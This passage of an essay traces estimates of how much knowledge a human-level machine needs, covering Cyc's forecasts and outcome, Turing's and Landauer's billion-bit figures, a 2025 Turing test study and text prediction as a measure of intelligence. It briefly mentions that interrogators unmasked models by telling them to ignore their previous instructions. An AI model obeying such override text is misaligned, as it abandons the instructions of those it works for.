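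Lenat and colleagues expected this general knowledge to make expert systems less fragile. For example, a medical program might have the rule that a patient who reports a symptom has that symptom. A programmer would normally have to think of the exceptions one at a time. Cyc was supposed to derive them from its knowledge of conversation and memory, such as that the patient might have misunderstood the question, forgotten the answer or preferred not to give it.

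### Three routes to a million frames

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that a knowledge base of under a million frames would significantly improve performance, because "That's about all that people know!" They supported the figure with three estimates that they described as independent:

- **The encyclopedia:** 30,000 articles × 30 frames per article = 900,000 frames.
- **The dictionary:** 200,000 words × one frame for each of a few languages. Five languages would give a million. This estimate came from a Japanese project to build an electronic dictionary.
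- **Memory:** four new long-term memories an hour from birth to adulthood. Lenat and Feigenbaum put the time from birth to age 21 at 200,000 hours, which gives 800,000 memories. This estimate was Minsky's.

The agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks. Minsky and the computer scientist Alan Kay both took part in the meetings where many of the paper's ideas emerged, and a later version credited the encyclopedia estimate to Kay. Two of the three estimates therefore came from the same circle, whose members could easily have known each other's answers. Minsky had also been using the figure of one million since 1968.

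Each estimate relies on a number that nobody had measured. With ten frames per article instead of 30, the encyclopedia estimate would be 300,000 frames, and with 40 memories an hour, Minsky's would be 8 million memories. Minsky's 200,000 hours also include sleep. At 16 waking hours a day, a person is awake for about 123,000 hours by the age of 21, which reduces the total to roughly 490,000 memories. The dictionary estimate needs several languages to reach a million, but a machine has little need for a separate concept of water in each language.

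The estimates also measure different things. An encyclopedia contains public knowledge, whereas much of what a person learns while growing up is about their own home, family and friends, as Lenat and Feigenbaum themselves pointed out. Any match between the two totals is therefore partly a coincidence.

Cyc's own plan suggested a lower figure. Lenat and colleagues expected about 10,000 frames after the first 400 articles, half of them very general concepts that later articles could reuse. The other 5,000 frames average 12.5 per article, which gives 375,000 for the whole encyclopedia.

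Lenat and Feigenbaum knew that counting neurons and synapses leads to much larger numbers, but they set those numbers aside because nobody knew how the brain stores memories in synapses. They also ignored estimates based on the detail in mental images, because psychologists disagreed about whether people store such images or fill them in from expectations. This uncertainty was a fair reason not to treat the brain's raw capacity as a requirement, but it did not show that their estimate of a million entries was correct. They added that a million entries allow a trillion one-step inferences between pairs, so a small stock of knowledge could produce many different conclusions.

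### The forecast

In 1985 Lenat and colleagues estimated that encoding the encyclopedia's 30,000 articles would take about 150 person-years. They assumed that most articles were one paragraph long and that a worker could encode one paragraph a day, 200 days a year. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had nine times as many articles, each about five times as long, so encoding it at the same pace would have taken nearly 7,000 person-years.

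By 1987 the forecast was about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. That implies 5,000 frames per person-year, or one every 24 minutes in a 2,000-hour working year. Later accounts put Lenat's 1986 estimate at 350 or 1,000 person-years, but both figures are well above what he and his co-authors published in the years before and after.

Lenat and Feigenbaum meant hand entry to be only the first stage. They argued that the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. Once Cyc knew enough, it would learn faster by reading than from hand entry, and once it had caught up with human knowledge, it would have to make its own discoveries. They expected hand entry and learning from language to take about a decade each and to end in human-level breadth and depth of knowledge, which implies a date of around 2007. They were less confident about this programme than about the Knowledge Principle.

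Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, gave a more exact date for when Cyc would switch from having knowledge typed in to learning by reading. Cyc had started in September 1984, and the switch was still expected ten years after that start, so his half-joking answer to the title was "September 1, 1994."

### The rising target

Estimates of how many entries Cyc needed kept growing, rising about a hundredfold between 1987 and 1991. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that authors can assume their readers know many hundreds of thousands of things about the world, or perhaps a few million. When they published a longer version of their paper in 1991, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith noted in a review that the number had become perhaps a few hundred million.

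In 1989 Lenat wrote of "tens of millions" of facts, methods and stories that everybody knows. Cyc then had about half a million entries. He expected it to have ten times as many by the middle of 1990 and ten times as many again, or 50 million, by the end of 1994. In 2001 he predicted that Cyc would reach 100 million assertions by 2007, matching the number of things a typical person knows.

Part of the rise comes from a change of unit. A frame contains many separate statements. By around 1990, Cyc had about a million assertions on 50,000 concepts, or 20 per concept, and at that ratio a million frames would contain 20 million assertions. The change of unit doesn't explain the hundredfold rise, because both figures in that comparison were for the number of things a reader knows.

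A growing target was a bad sign for Cyc in particular, because its plan depended on a sharp fall in the number of new common-sense frames needed per article. When the project began, each new article required dozens. Lenat and colleagues guessed that the rate would settle at about 0.1 per article after the first few thousand articles, because the general knowledge would already be in place, but nobody had yet observed such a rate. At 0.1 per article, the last 27,000 articles would need only 2,700 new common-sense frames, compared with 648,000 at two dozen per article.

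In 1989 Lenat reported that the basic concepts were converging and that each new fact took less and less work to enter, but he did not give a rate per article. Facts can get easier to add even if the list never ends. Lenat and his colleagues had said in advance that a failure to converge would be an interesting finding about common sense, and that the way to find out how large the knowledge base would be was to build it.

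### Smith's and Dreyfus's objections

Smith's review, *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991), questioned whether a list of statements could amount to knowledge. He thought Lenat and Feigenbaum had gone straight from the broad intuition that knowledge is power to details about frames, without a theory of how statements get their meaning. An encyclopedia is useful because its readers already live in the world it describes. Smith argued that much of what a thinking being knows is implicit, and that meaning depends on context, use and taking part in the world. If so, the number of entries is a poor measure of how close a machine is to understanding them.

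Lenat's team recorded context explicitly by grouping Cyc's assertions into collections that share assumptions, so that Socrates could be alive in a collection about 450 BC and dead in one about the present. In *Conciliating approaches to AI*, a note to Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1990) thought the approaches were more compatible than Smith's polemical tone suggested. He pointed out that Cyc had recently adopted more logic, and that researchers on both sides were looking for ways to formalise context. But grouping assertions this way created more work. By 2010 Cyc had more than 20,000 collections, and a trained specialist could need several minutes to choose the right one for a new entry.

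The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had criticised this kind of counting since *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), in which he quoted Minsky's 100,000 facts. Dreyfus argued that the hardest problem is to know which facts matter in a given situation. Rules about relevance don't solve it, because the machine must then determine which of those rules apply. Someone who learns more about a situation usually sees what matters faster, whereas a program with more statements has more to search. It would also have to sort through the trillion possible inferences that made a million frames look powerful.

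Lenat and Feigenbaum chose to postpone this problem. They proposed to wait until Cyc was finding useful analogies through long searches, then study what extra knowledge people use to avoid those searches, and add it. This plan treats relevance as more knowledge to write down, which Dreyfus thought could not work. Cyc's history gives him some support, since it suggests that knowledge was not the only thing missing. The project had two dozen specialised inference methods in 1989 and eventually more than a thousand, because general methods were too slow.

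Dreyfus also argued that common sense rests on having a body and on skills that people can't put into words. For example, knowing what a chair is includes knowing how to sit in one. Lenat and Feigenbaum answered that Cyc needed only enough description of perception, movement and emotion to understand people who have them. They later cited Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth and had never used her hands, but she had learned a great deal from books read to her. Dreyfus replied that Madeleine still had a human body and human feelings. Her case shows that a person can acquire a lot of common sense through language, but not that a machine without a body could.

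### What became of Cyc

Liu's *Cyc*, a 2025 obituary for the Cyc project, puts the final totals at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Digital Watch's *Limits of Rule-Based AI* gives 25 million rules. Such rule counts often include simple assertions as well as if-then rules.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Size | under 1 million frames | 25 to 30 million assertions |
| Labour | 150 person-years (1985), 200 (1987) | about 2,000 person-years |
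| Cost | $50 million | about $200 million |
| Cyc learns mostly by reading | about 1994 | not achieved |
| New common-sense frames per article | 0.1 after a few thousand articles | falling effort reported in 1989, without a rate |

The labour forecast was too low by a factor of ten, and the cost forecast by a factor of four. Cyc seems to have reached the size that Lenat and Feigenbaum called for. At 20 assertions per concept, 30 million assertions would describe about 1.5 million concepts, although the ratio may have changed as the system grew. They had also thought that 20 to 50 percent of common knowledge would be enough for Cyc to continue learning on its own, so by their estimates it should have been able to do so.

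Liu found no evidence that Cyc had ever shown general intelligence. In 2016 Lenat spoke of the "doneness" of Cyc and said most of what remained to be added belonged to particular specialities. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find candidates for clinical studies. Doctors could ask for patients with, for example, bacteria after a certain heart procedure, and the system was meant to find suitable ones and show the reasoning behind each choice. The work was useful, but the developers had to add new medical information and a new interface, much as they would for an ordinary expert system.

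Other assessments are more favorable. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted a researcher whose group had used Cyc's representations for decades. The researcher said that knowledge bases with a billion facts are now common in industry, but that Cyc can still express a wider range of human thought. Stephen Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called Cyc "a magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it. He thought it showed the need for frameworks that go beyond logic.

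### What failed and what held up

The clearest failure was the claim that machines needed hand-entered knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that learning could not get a machine to the point where it could gain much from reading, so people would have to supply the first large stock of knowledge. Lenat (1995) still held that the only solution was to start with a million handwritten axioms. He gave examples of ambiguous sentences about boxes and pens, or police and demonstrators, and wrote that statistics about words do not resolve them. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3, which learned from text without any hand-entered facts, resolved nearly 90 percent of a standard set of such puzzles.

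Language models have learned common sense from text, which Minsky had good reason to doubt a machine could do. In *Commonsense Knowledge and Reasoning* he told a story in which Mary, invited to Jack's party, wonders whether he would like a kite and then shakes her piggy bank, which makes no sound. Readers know that she wants to buy a present and has no money, but people seldom write such things down because everyone knows them. Yet even when a story doesn't state that guests bring presents, the assumption affects what happens next, and a model can pick it up by learning to predict the text of thousands of such stories. Language models also proved Minsky wrong about large neural networks, which he expected would "never develop much cleverness" because they represent knowledge as numbers.

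General ability also turned out not to require knowledge in the form of explicit entries. A language model has no separate entry for the fact that people can't be in two places at once. This vindicates much of what Smith and Dreyfus said about lists of statements. Dreyfus's argument about the body has held up less well, since language models have acquired a great deal of common sense without one. An advantage of explicit entries over language models is that a person can read an entry, correct it and follow the chain of reasoning that used it.

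The count is harder to judge, since Cyc may have failed because of how it used its 30 million assertions. A rough conversion to bits suggests that quantity was not the main problem. If an assertion connects two concepts by a relation, and each of these three terms is one of a million possibilities, then each term takes about 20 bits to specify. The assertion takes 60 bits, and 30 million assertions take 1.8 × 10⁹. Complex rules would need more, but this is already close to Landauer's figure for human memory. At 2 bits per parameter, a language model with about a billion parameters could hold as much, and models half that size now match GPT-3's exam scores. By the same conversion, Minsky's 100,000 facts come to 6 × 10⁶ bits, and 300 million facts to 1.8 × 10¹⁰. Today's largest open models can store over a hundred times the larger figure, though nobody knows how much of that capacity they need.

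The emphasis on breadth has held up much better. The most capable language models learned from text on almost every subject, and they can handle sudden changes of topic that expert systems could not. But Lenat and Feigenbaum also wrote that "almost all the power is in the bulk knowledge", which now looks too strong if it refers to facts. DeepSeek's smaller models recall far fewer facts than its largest one but do nearly as well on many reasoning tests.

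The claim that knowing more speeds up learning also fits later results. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples, but only after training on a vast amount of text. SmolLM3 likewise needed far less text to learn to follow instructions than to learn to predict language. These cases are not controlled tests, since following instructions may be easier to learn than a language.

Lenat wrongly concluded that a machine that knew nothing could not start by reading. Such a machine does learn slowly, and language models have needed far more text than any person could read. But developers could train them this way once computation became cheap enough. At its peak speed of about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, the Cray-2, one of the fastest supercomputers in 1987, would have taken about five million years to train GPT-3.

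## The billion-bit estimates of Turing and Landauer

In 1950 Alan Turing estimated that a machine would need about 10⁹ bits of storage to play the imitation game, based on rough figures for the brain and an encyclopedia. In 1986 Thomas Landauer estimated that a person remembers about the same amount after a lifetime, based on experiments on how much people retain of what they read, see and hear. Neither man counted facts, which was the method Cyc's builders used.

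### How Turing reached his figure

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) defined a machine's storage capacity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of states it can be in. A wheel with three positions has a capacity of log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. He calculated that the Manchester computer had a capacity of 174,380 bits, counting 64 magnetic tracks of 2,560 bits each, eight electronic tubes of 1,280 bits each and about 300 bits elsewhere. A machine with 10⁹ bits would have nearly 6,000 times that capacity.

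Turing cited estimates of the brain's storage that ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits and said he inclined to the lower values. He believed that the higher kinds of thinking use only a very small fraction of this storage and that most of the rest holds visual impressions. He therefore wrote that he would be surprised if the imitation game required more than 10⁹ bits, "at any rate against a blind man", whose answers would not draw on visual memories. He did not derive the 10⁹ figure or give evidence for the size of the fraction.

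Turing had used the same argument in a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, where he put the memory of the human brain at about 10¹⁰ bits and again supposed that most of it was used for visual impressions. The 1947 figure is ten times the 1950 one because it covers the whole brain, not just the part needed for conversation. It is also the bottom of the range he gave for the brain in 1950, so his view of the brain seems not to have changed much.

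Turing's one comparison with something measurable was the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which he put at 2 × 10⁹ bits. That edition has roughly 44 million words. At six characters a word, including the space, and eight bits a character, that is 2.1 × 10⁹ bits, so his figure matches uncompressed text. Compressed to 1 bit per character, the same text would take under 3 × 10⁸ bits. Turing's 10⁹ bits would therefore hold about half the encyclopedia uncompressed, or more than three compressed copies. That looks like ample text for a five-minute conversation, but it doesn't include whatever the machine needs to understand the questions.

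Turing also thought that machines were already fast enough, because their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. This was a much worse mistake than any he made about storage. The brain's 10¹¹ nerve cells all work at once, whereas a computer of 1950 carried out one instruction at a time, at roughly a thousand a second. A language model with half a billion parameters needs about 10⁹ operations per token, which would take a machine of that speed a million seconds, or nearly 12 days.

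### Sixty programmers or a child machine

If the machine needs 10⁹ bits, someone has to supply them. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, which is equivalent to three 40-character lines of modern code. He reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, provided that nothing went into the wastepaper basket:

60 people × 1,000 bits a day × 365 days × 50 years = 1.1 × 10⁹ bits

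Turing's estimate comes to 3,000 person-years, assuming no days off. Lenat's team later put about 2,000 person-years into Cyc and produced, by a rough conversion, a similar number of bits. So Turing had a realistic idea of how much work it would take to write a billion bits by hand. He never recommended doing it that way, though. He remarked that "Some more expeditious method seems desirable" and went on to discuss the child machine.

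Turing pictured a child's brain as a new notebook, with "Rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." If the mechanism is small enough, people can program it and fill the blank sheets through education. He did not expect the first child machine to be good. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a suitable change instead of waiting for a random one.

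Turing saw that a pupil who learns only from rewards and punishments can receive no more bits than there are rewards and punishments. A poem of 1,500 characters contains about 1,500 bits, so a child who had to discover it by guessing would need about 1,500 yes-or-no answers, with a blow for each "no". Turing concluded that the teacher also needs a channel that carries language. Developers of language models likewise put in nearly all of the information as text and use rewards only afterwards, to improve what the model does with it.

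Turing underestimated how much teaching a child machine would need. As a first approximation, he assumed that it would take about as much work as bringing up a human child, but Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, more than any child could hear or read. He correctly predicted that the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the pupil. He had also tried the method himself on a simple child machine, but admitted that his way of teaching it was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

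### How the prediction turned out

Turing predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with about 10⁹ bits of storage would play the imitation game well enough to fool an average interrogator at least 30 percent of the time after five minutes of questioning.

The storage Turing forecast for 2000 arrived on time, since an ordinary desktop computer that year had about 10⁹ bits of working memory, but nobody had a program that could use it. The chatbot ALICE won the Loebner Prize, a contest based on Turing's test, in 2000, 2001 and 2004. Warren Smith's *Information content of human intelligence and life* (2006) lists the compressed code of a later version at 1.8 megabytes, or about 1.4 × 10⁷ bits. So the winner in 2000 used something like 1 or 2 percent of the storage Turing had allowed.

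*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first convincing pass in the full three-party game. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for hiring research participants. In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. Some of the models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background such as recent news. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were not just guessing. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

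| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if interrogators couldn't reliably do better than chance at telling it from a person, which is a stricter standard than Turing's. Both models with the persona passed, and interrogators judged GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, to be the human nearly three times out of four.

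The result came 75 years after Turing's paper, so the forecast was about 25 years too early. It came true slightly earlier if we count an easier version of the test, in which the interrogator talks to a single witness. In a 2024 study by the same two researchers, people took GPT-4 for a human 54 percent of the time. But in three-party tests of older language models, interrogators identified the machine more than 90 percent of the time.

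Turing's own threshold of 30 percent is rather weak. ELIZA came within three points of it among the Prolific participants, and nobody thinks ELIZA is intelligent. In 2014 a scripted chatbot called Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in a second language, which could excuse almost any bad answer. It fooled 10 of 30 judges at an event in London, and the organisers announced that it had passed.

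The interrogators in the 2025 test also asked fairly easy questions. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. The median game had eight messages. Interrogators did best when they said something bizarre to see how the witness would react, or told it to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried either. One of the more reliable clues was a gap in knowledge, since a witness who didn't know something any AI should know was usually the person. Turing had anticipated this in a sample exchange where the witness takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gets the answer wrong by 100.

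### How small a machine could pass

Llama 3.1 405B is the only model of known size that passed this test by the stricter standard. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.5. At 16 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B occupies 6.5 × 10¹² bits, or 6,500 times Turing's figure. Even counting only the 2 bits of knowledge that each parameter seems to hold, the total is 8 × 10¹¹ bits.

This does not show that the game requires anything close to 10¹² bits. A model of that size holds a lot of knowledge that it must hide to pass. Instructions mattered more than size in this experiment, since the persona raised Llama's score from 38 to 56 percent without changing its parameters. GPT-4o, a capable model that was not given the persona, did no better than ELIZA.

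A model that fits into 10⁹ bits can have about 60 million parameters at 16 bits each, or 250 million at 4 bits each. The half-billion-parameter model that matches GPT-3's exam score takes up 8 × 10⁹ bits at 16 bits per parameter and about 2 × 10⁹ at 4 bits, though it would probably lose some knowledge if compressed that far. Turing's figure is within a factor of ten of the size of a model that answers exam questions about as well as GPT-3. But exam scores don't measure how well a model holds a conversation, and a model this small may lose the thread or contradict itself in ways that reveal it is a machine. I don't think the evidence is strong enough to put the minimum at 10⁹ bits, but Turing's estimate seems more likely to be off by one or two orders of magnitude than by the factor of 6,500.

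### How Landauer measured memory

Landauer treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future, as Merkle puts it, and measured how much information came out at the far end. He drew on his own experiments and other people's, in which participants studied some material and took a test minutes to days later. The tests often used true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, because even a vague memory can help someone choose the right answer. Many of the experiments also tested people who had never seen the material, to find out how much anyone could guess. The calculation was then the same each time:

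rate = (information shown by those who studied − information shown by those who did not) ÷ study time

To estimate the rate for reading, Landauer removed words at random from a passage and asked people to fill them in. According to Warren Smith, people who had never seen the passage got 48 percent of the words right, and people who had read it earlier got 63 percent. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so the increase from 48 to 63 percent corresponds to log₂(63/48), or about 0.4 bits per word. At a reading speed of about three words a second, this gives 1.2 bits per second.

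Pictures needed a different method, because people recognise them instead of filling in gaps. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, explain that Landauer imagined the brain giving each picture a random code. A person wrongly recognises a new picture when its code happens to match one already in memory. If the person has stored N pictures with codes of b bits, the chance of a false match is about N/2ᵇ. Rearranging this gives the length of the code from the share f of new pictures that people wrongly recognise:

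b = log₂(N/f)

For example, someone who studies 1,000 pictures and then wrongly recognises 10 percent of new ones must be using codes of about log₂(10,000) = 13.3 bits. Landauer estimated 10 to 14 bits per picture and put the rate at 2.3 bits per second. Two later studies using the same technique found 13.8 bits for adults and 10.4 bits for children aged four and six. These figures cover only the information needed to tell one picture from another, so they would leave out any detail the test did not require.

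Landauer made similar estimates for spoken words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. The rates were all between about 1 and 3 bits per second, which is close for such different material.

He also estimated how much information people need for things they can evidently do. For example, he used a dictionary to estimate how many words Stanford students knew, and allowed 30 to 50 bits for the sound of each word. Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues have since estimated that an average 20-year-old American knows 42,000 words, not counting inflected forms such as plurals. At 30 to 50 bits each, their sounds would take between 1.3 and 2.1 million bits. Mollica and Piantadosi write that all of Landauer's estimates converged on the order of 10⁹ bits, but the sounds of words account for only about a five-hundredth of that. The rest has to come from what the words mean and from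 everything else a person knows.

Mollica and Piantadosi tried to measure the meanings as well. They treated a word's meaning as a position in a space with about 300 dimensions, and found that knowing a word narrows its position by roughly 1 bit per dimension. For 40,000 words, this gives 300 × 40,000 = 12 million bits. The sounds of the words add about 400,000 bits, word frequencies 80,000 and grammar about 700. The total is 12.5 million bits, with a plausible range from 0.8 million to 41 million. Learning that much over 18 years means learning about 1,900 bits a day. At Landauer's rate of 2 bits per second, a young person takes in 115,000 bits in a 16-hour day, so a language would account for less than 2 percent of the total.

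### The lifetime total

Landauer extended the rate of 2 bits per second over a lifetime of 70 years with 16 waking hours a day:

2 bits × 3,600 seconds × 16 hours × 365 days × 70 years = 2.9 × 10⁹ bits

This sum ignores forgetting. Landauer estimated that people lose about 10⁻⁹ of what they remember each second, which means that half of it disappears in 22 years. He was uneasy about how crude this number was. If r is the rate of learning and λ the rate of loss, the amount M that a person remembers after time t is

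M = (r/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))

Averaged over day and night, r is 1.33 bits per second. With λ = 10⁻⁹ and t = 2.2 × 10⁹ seconds, or 70 years, M comes to about 1.2 × 10⁹ bits. M cannot exceed r/λ = 1.33 × 10⁹ bits, the level at which forgetting would cancel out learning. By this formula, a 70-year-old has reached almost 90 percent of that limit.

The assumption of steady learning probably makes the total too high. Participants in a memory experiment pay attention to new material, whereas people spend much of an ordinary day on things they have done many times before.

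Warren Smith argues, by contrast, that Landauer's method underestimates the information gained from reading. The method treats a 50 percent success rate at guessing words as 1 bit per word, but the average can be higher. If half the words are obvious and the other half each have 64 equally likely candidates, people will guess about half of them correctly, but the average is 3 bits per word. Smith assumed 10 bits per word and counted the 15 percent of words that reading had helped people fill in, which gives 1.5 bits per word, or 4.5 bits per second. He settled on a lifetime total of about 10¹⁰ bits.

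Smith's objection to the formula is sound, but his correction depends heavily on the figure of 10 bits per word. If a word has five characters and each character carries 1 bit, a word carries 5 bits, and the same calculation gives 2.25 bits per second, very near Landauer's overall figure. Landauer claimed to be right only within an order of magnitude, and neither version of the correction puts his estimate far outside that range.

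### What the tests leave out

A more serious objection is that such tests miss skills and perception. Merkle pointed out that Landauer had not measured how much people learn when they learn to ride a bicycle. The tests also don't measure how much information people need to recognise a face from an unfamiliar angle or follow speech in a noisy room.

The computer scientist Lawrence Hunter called the estimate "deeply flawed" at the start of *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988). Landauer replied with *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. That distinction is a fair defence of the measurement, but a machine that matches a person would need the underlying capacities too, so Landauer's figure cannot be the whole requirement.

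Artificial networks give some idea of how much perception might add. ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015 that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, has about 25 million parameters. At 32 bits each, they take up 8 × 10⁸ bits, nearly as much as Landauer's total for a whole life, for one fairly narrow visual skill. The parameters certainly hold less useful information than that, but it would still be surprising if all of a person's sight, hearing and movement added nothing significant to the total.

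Landauer's tests also do not measure how efficiently the brain stores what it remembers. Smith notes that people might use ten physical bits for every bit that shows up in a test. That would not affect the estimate of functional memory, but an engineer who copied the brain's method would need the extra storage.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister took another approach to human limits, looking at how fast people can use information when trying as hard as they can. Their figure of about 10 bits per second comes partly from competitions. A Rubik's Cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record holder studied a cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A pack of cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and the record for memorising one was 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits per second. In a five-minute contest, the champion recalled 1,467 binary digits,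 or 4.9 bits per second.

These rates are compatible with Landauer's. His participants were mostly reading or looking at pictures normally, so it makes sense that champions using special techniques for a few seconds or minutes would take in several times as much.

Zheng and Meister list some values well above 10, such as 39 for speech in 17 languages, compared with 13 for listening to English. These two values differ partly because the methods remove different amounts of the predictability of language. The figure of 10 is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

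The most striking evidence against a low limit comes from a woman known as Elizabeth, whom researchers tested around 1970. She looked at a pattern of random dots with one eye and later at a second pattern with the other eye. People normally see a three-dimensional shape in such a pair only when they view both patterns together, but Elizabeth could apparently combine the second pattern with her memory of the first. Zheng and Meister calculate that memorising a pattern of 10,000 dots in two minutes would require a rate of about 100 bits per second. Warren Smith describes a test with a million dots, from which he derives a rate between 20 and 16,000 bits per second and a possible lifetime memory of 10¹³ bits.

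That would overturn Landauer's estimate if it held up, but the evidence comes from one person. Smith himself notes that the hidden shapes were simple, so Elizabeth might have needed to remember only 1 percent of the dots. Zheng and Meister add that nobody has published a supporting result, although such a surprising claim should have prompted many attempts. They also argue that people with photographic memories would easily win memory contests.

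Better-documented feats of memory are consistent with the low rates. A group of Jewish scholars known as the Shass Pollak memorised the Babylonian Talmud so exactly that they could name the word at a given place on any of its 5,422 pages. Smith estimates that the text contains at least 2 × 10⁷ bits after compression. At 2 bits per second, a person could memorise that in about 2,800 hours, or three years at two and a half hours a day.

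Another objection is that people absorb a great deal without being aware of it. Zheng and Meister reply by citing an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual systems. The kittens had learned that lines fall within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, which takes only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The example works well for simple statistics like this but is less convincing for learning to recognise objects, which takes an artificial network millions of parameters.

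The figure of 10 bits per second also depends on counting only output that changes the outcome of a task. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei has objected that Zheng and Meister leave out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a stumble, and that including them would make the rate far higher. This is a strong objection to using the figure as a measure of everything the brain does, but it matters less for memory, because the body uses most of those signals once and doesn't need to store them.

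### Merkle's inference about hardware

Landauer's low figure led Merkle to suggest in 1988 that people could build a machine with human abilities using "little more hardware than we now have", if they knew how to organise that hardware. Language models now allow a rough test of this idea.

The Cray-2 supercomputer of that period had two gigabytes of memory, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bits. That is more than ten times Landauer's estimate and enough to hold the half-billion-parameter model that matches GPT-3's exam score. At its peak speed, the Cray-2 could have run that model at two tokens a second, roughly the pace of slow speech. The hardware of 1988 could have answered exam questions in English far better than any program of the time did, so Merkle was right that organisation was a large part of what was missing.

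But finding that organisation took much more hardware than using it. Training the small model took about 5 × 10²² FLOP, which would have taken the Cray-2 more than 800,000 years. Merkle's argument concerned the size of the finished machine, and an estimate of what an adult remembers doesn't indicate how much computation is needed to discover how to store it.

The small model also falls well short of a person. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which its developer says can handle everyday programming and office work, takes up about 750 times the Cray-2's memory at 16 bits per parameter. The Cray-2 would have needed 16 seconds to produce each token, or about six hours for a 1,000-word answer. The model stores far more facts than any one person knows, so a human-level machine would not need all of that memory. Nobody has yet built a model that reasons as well as the best current ones but stores only as many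 facts as a person does, so it is unclear how much of the factor of 750 is necessary.

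## Predicting text as a measure of intelligence

Landauer asked people to fill in missing words to find out how much they remembered. Other researchers have used the same task as a test of general intelligence. Almost any kind of knowledge can help someone guess the next word, so a machine that predicts text as well as a person should know roughly what a person knows. If that is right, researchers could use a single number, the average bits per character, to measure how far a machine is from matching a person, without counting facts or measuring memories.

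In the sentence "Napoleon was born on Corsica in 1769 and died in 1821 at the age of 51," grammar is enough to predict the last "of", but predicting "Corsica" requires knowing where Napoleon was born, and predicting "51" requires subtraction. The two years narrow his age to 51 or 52, and a reader who also knows that he was born in August and died in May can rule out 52.

As in Landauer's reading test, a word with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to encode. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) calls this quantity surprisal. A program that treats every age from 1 to 100 as equally likely needs 6.6 bits for "51". One that can subtract needs 1 bit, and one that also knows the months needs almost none. The total for all the words is the size to which the program could compress the text.

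The usual way to compress text with a predictor is arithmetic coding. The compressor divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible next words in proportion to their predicted probabilities, keeps the part belonging to the actual word, and divides that part again for the word after it. Any number inside the final part identifies the whole text. A likely text ends in a wide part, so a number inside it can be written with few digits. The decompressor runs the same predictor and repeats the divisions to recover the text.

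### The entropy of English

The entropy of English is the average number of bits per character that the best possible predictor would need. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated it in 1951 by having people guess text one character at a time and counting the guesses each character took. The text contained only the 26 letters and the space. His main figures came from one person guessing 100 samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. When this person could see the previous 100 characters, their first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

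Shannon used such counts to estimate that the entropy was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. He couldn't narrow the range much because the number of guesses shows how someone ranked the letters but not how sure they were. A person who guesses "e" first may think it is 40 or 99 percent likely.

In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King got around this problem by having 12 people bet on each next letter in a 75-letter passage from the same biography. Each bettor divided their money among the 27 symbols, and the correct one paid 27 times the stake. Bettors who put a share p of their money on the correct symbol end up with 27p times as much, so the probabilities they gave to the correct symbols can be calculated from how fast their money grows. If it grows elevenfold per letter on average, the bettor's score is log₂(27/11), or 1.3 bits. Cover and King concluded that the entropy was at most about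 1.3 bits per character.

In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2006), the computer scientist Matt Mahoney thought this estimate was too high because people overestimate the chance of rare events, as they do when they buy lottery tickets. He simulated Shannon's game with predictors whose entropy he knew and estimated about 1 bit per character. Capital letters and punctuation add roughly another 0.25 bits.

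### Mahoney's argument and the Hutter Prize

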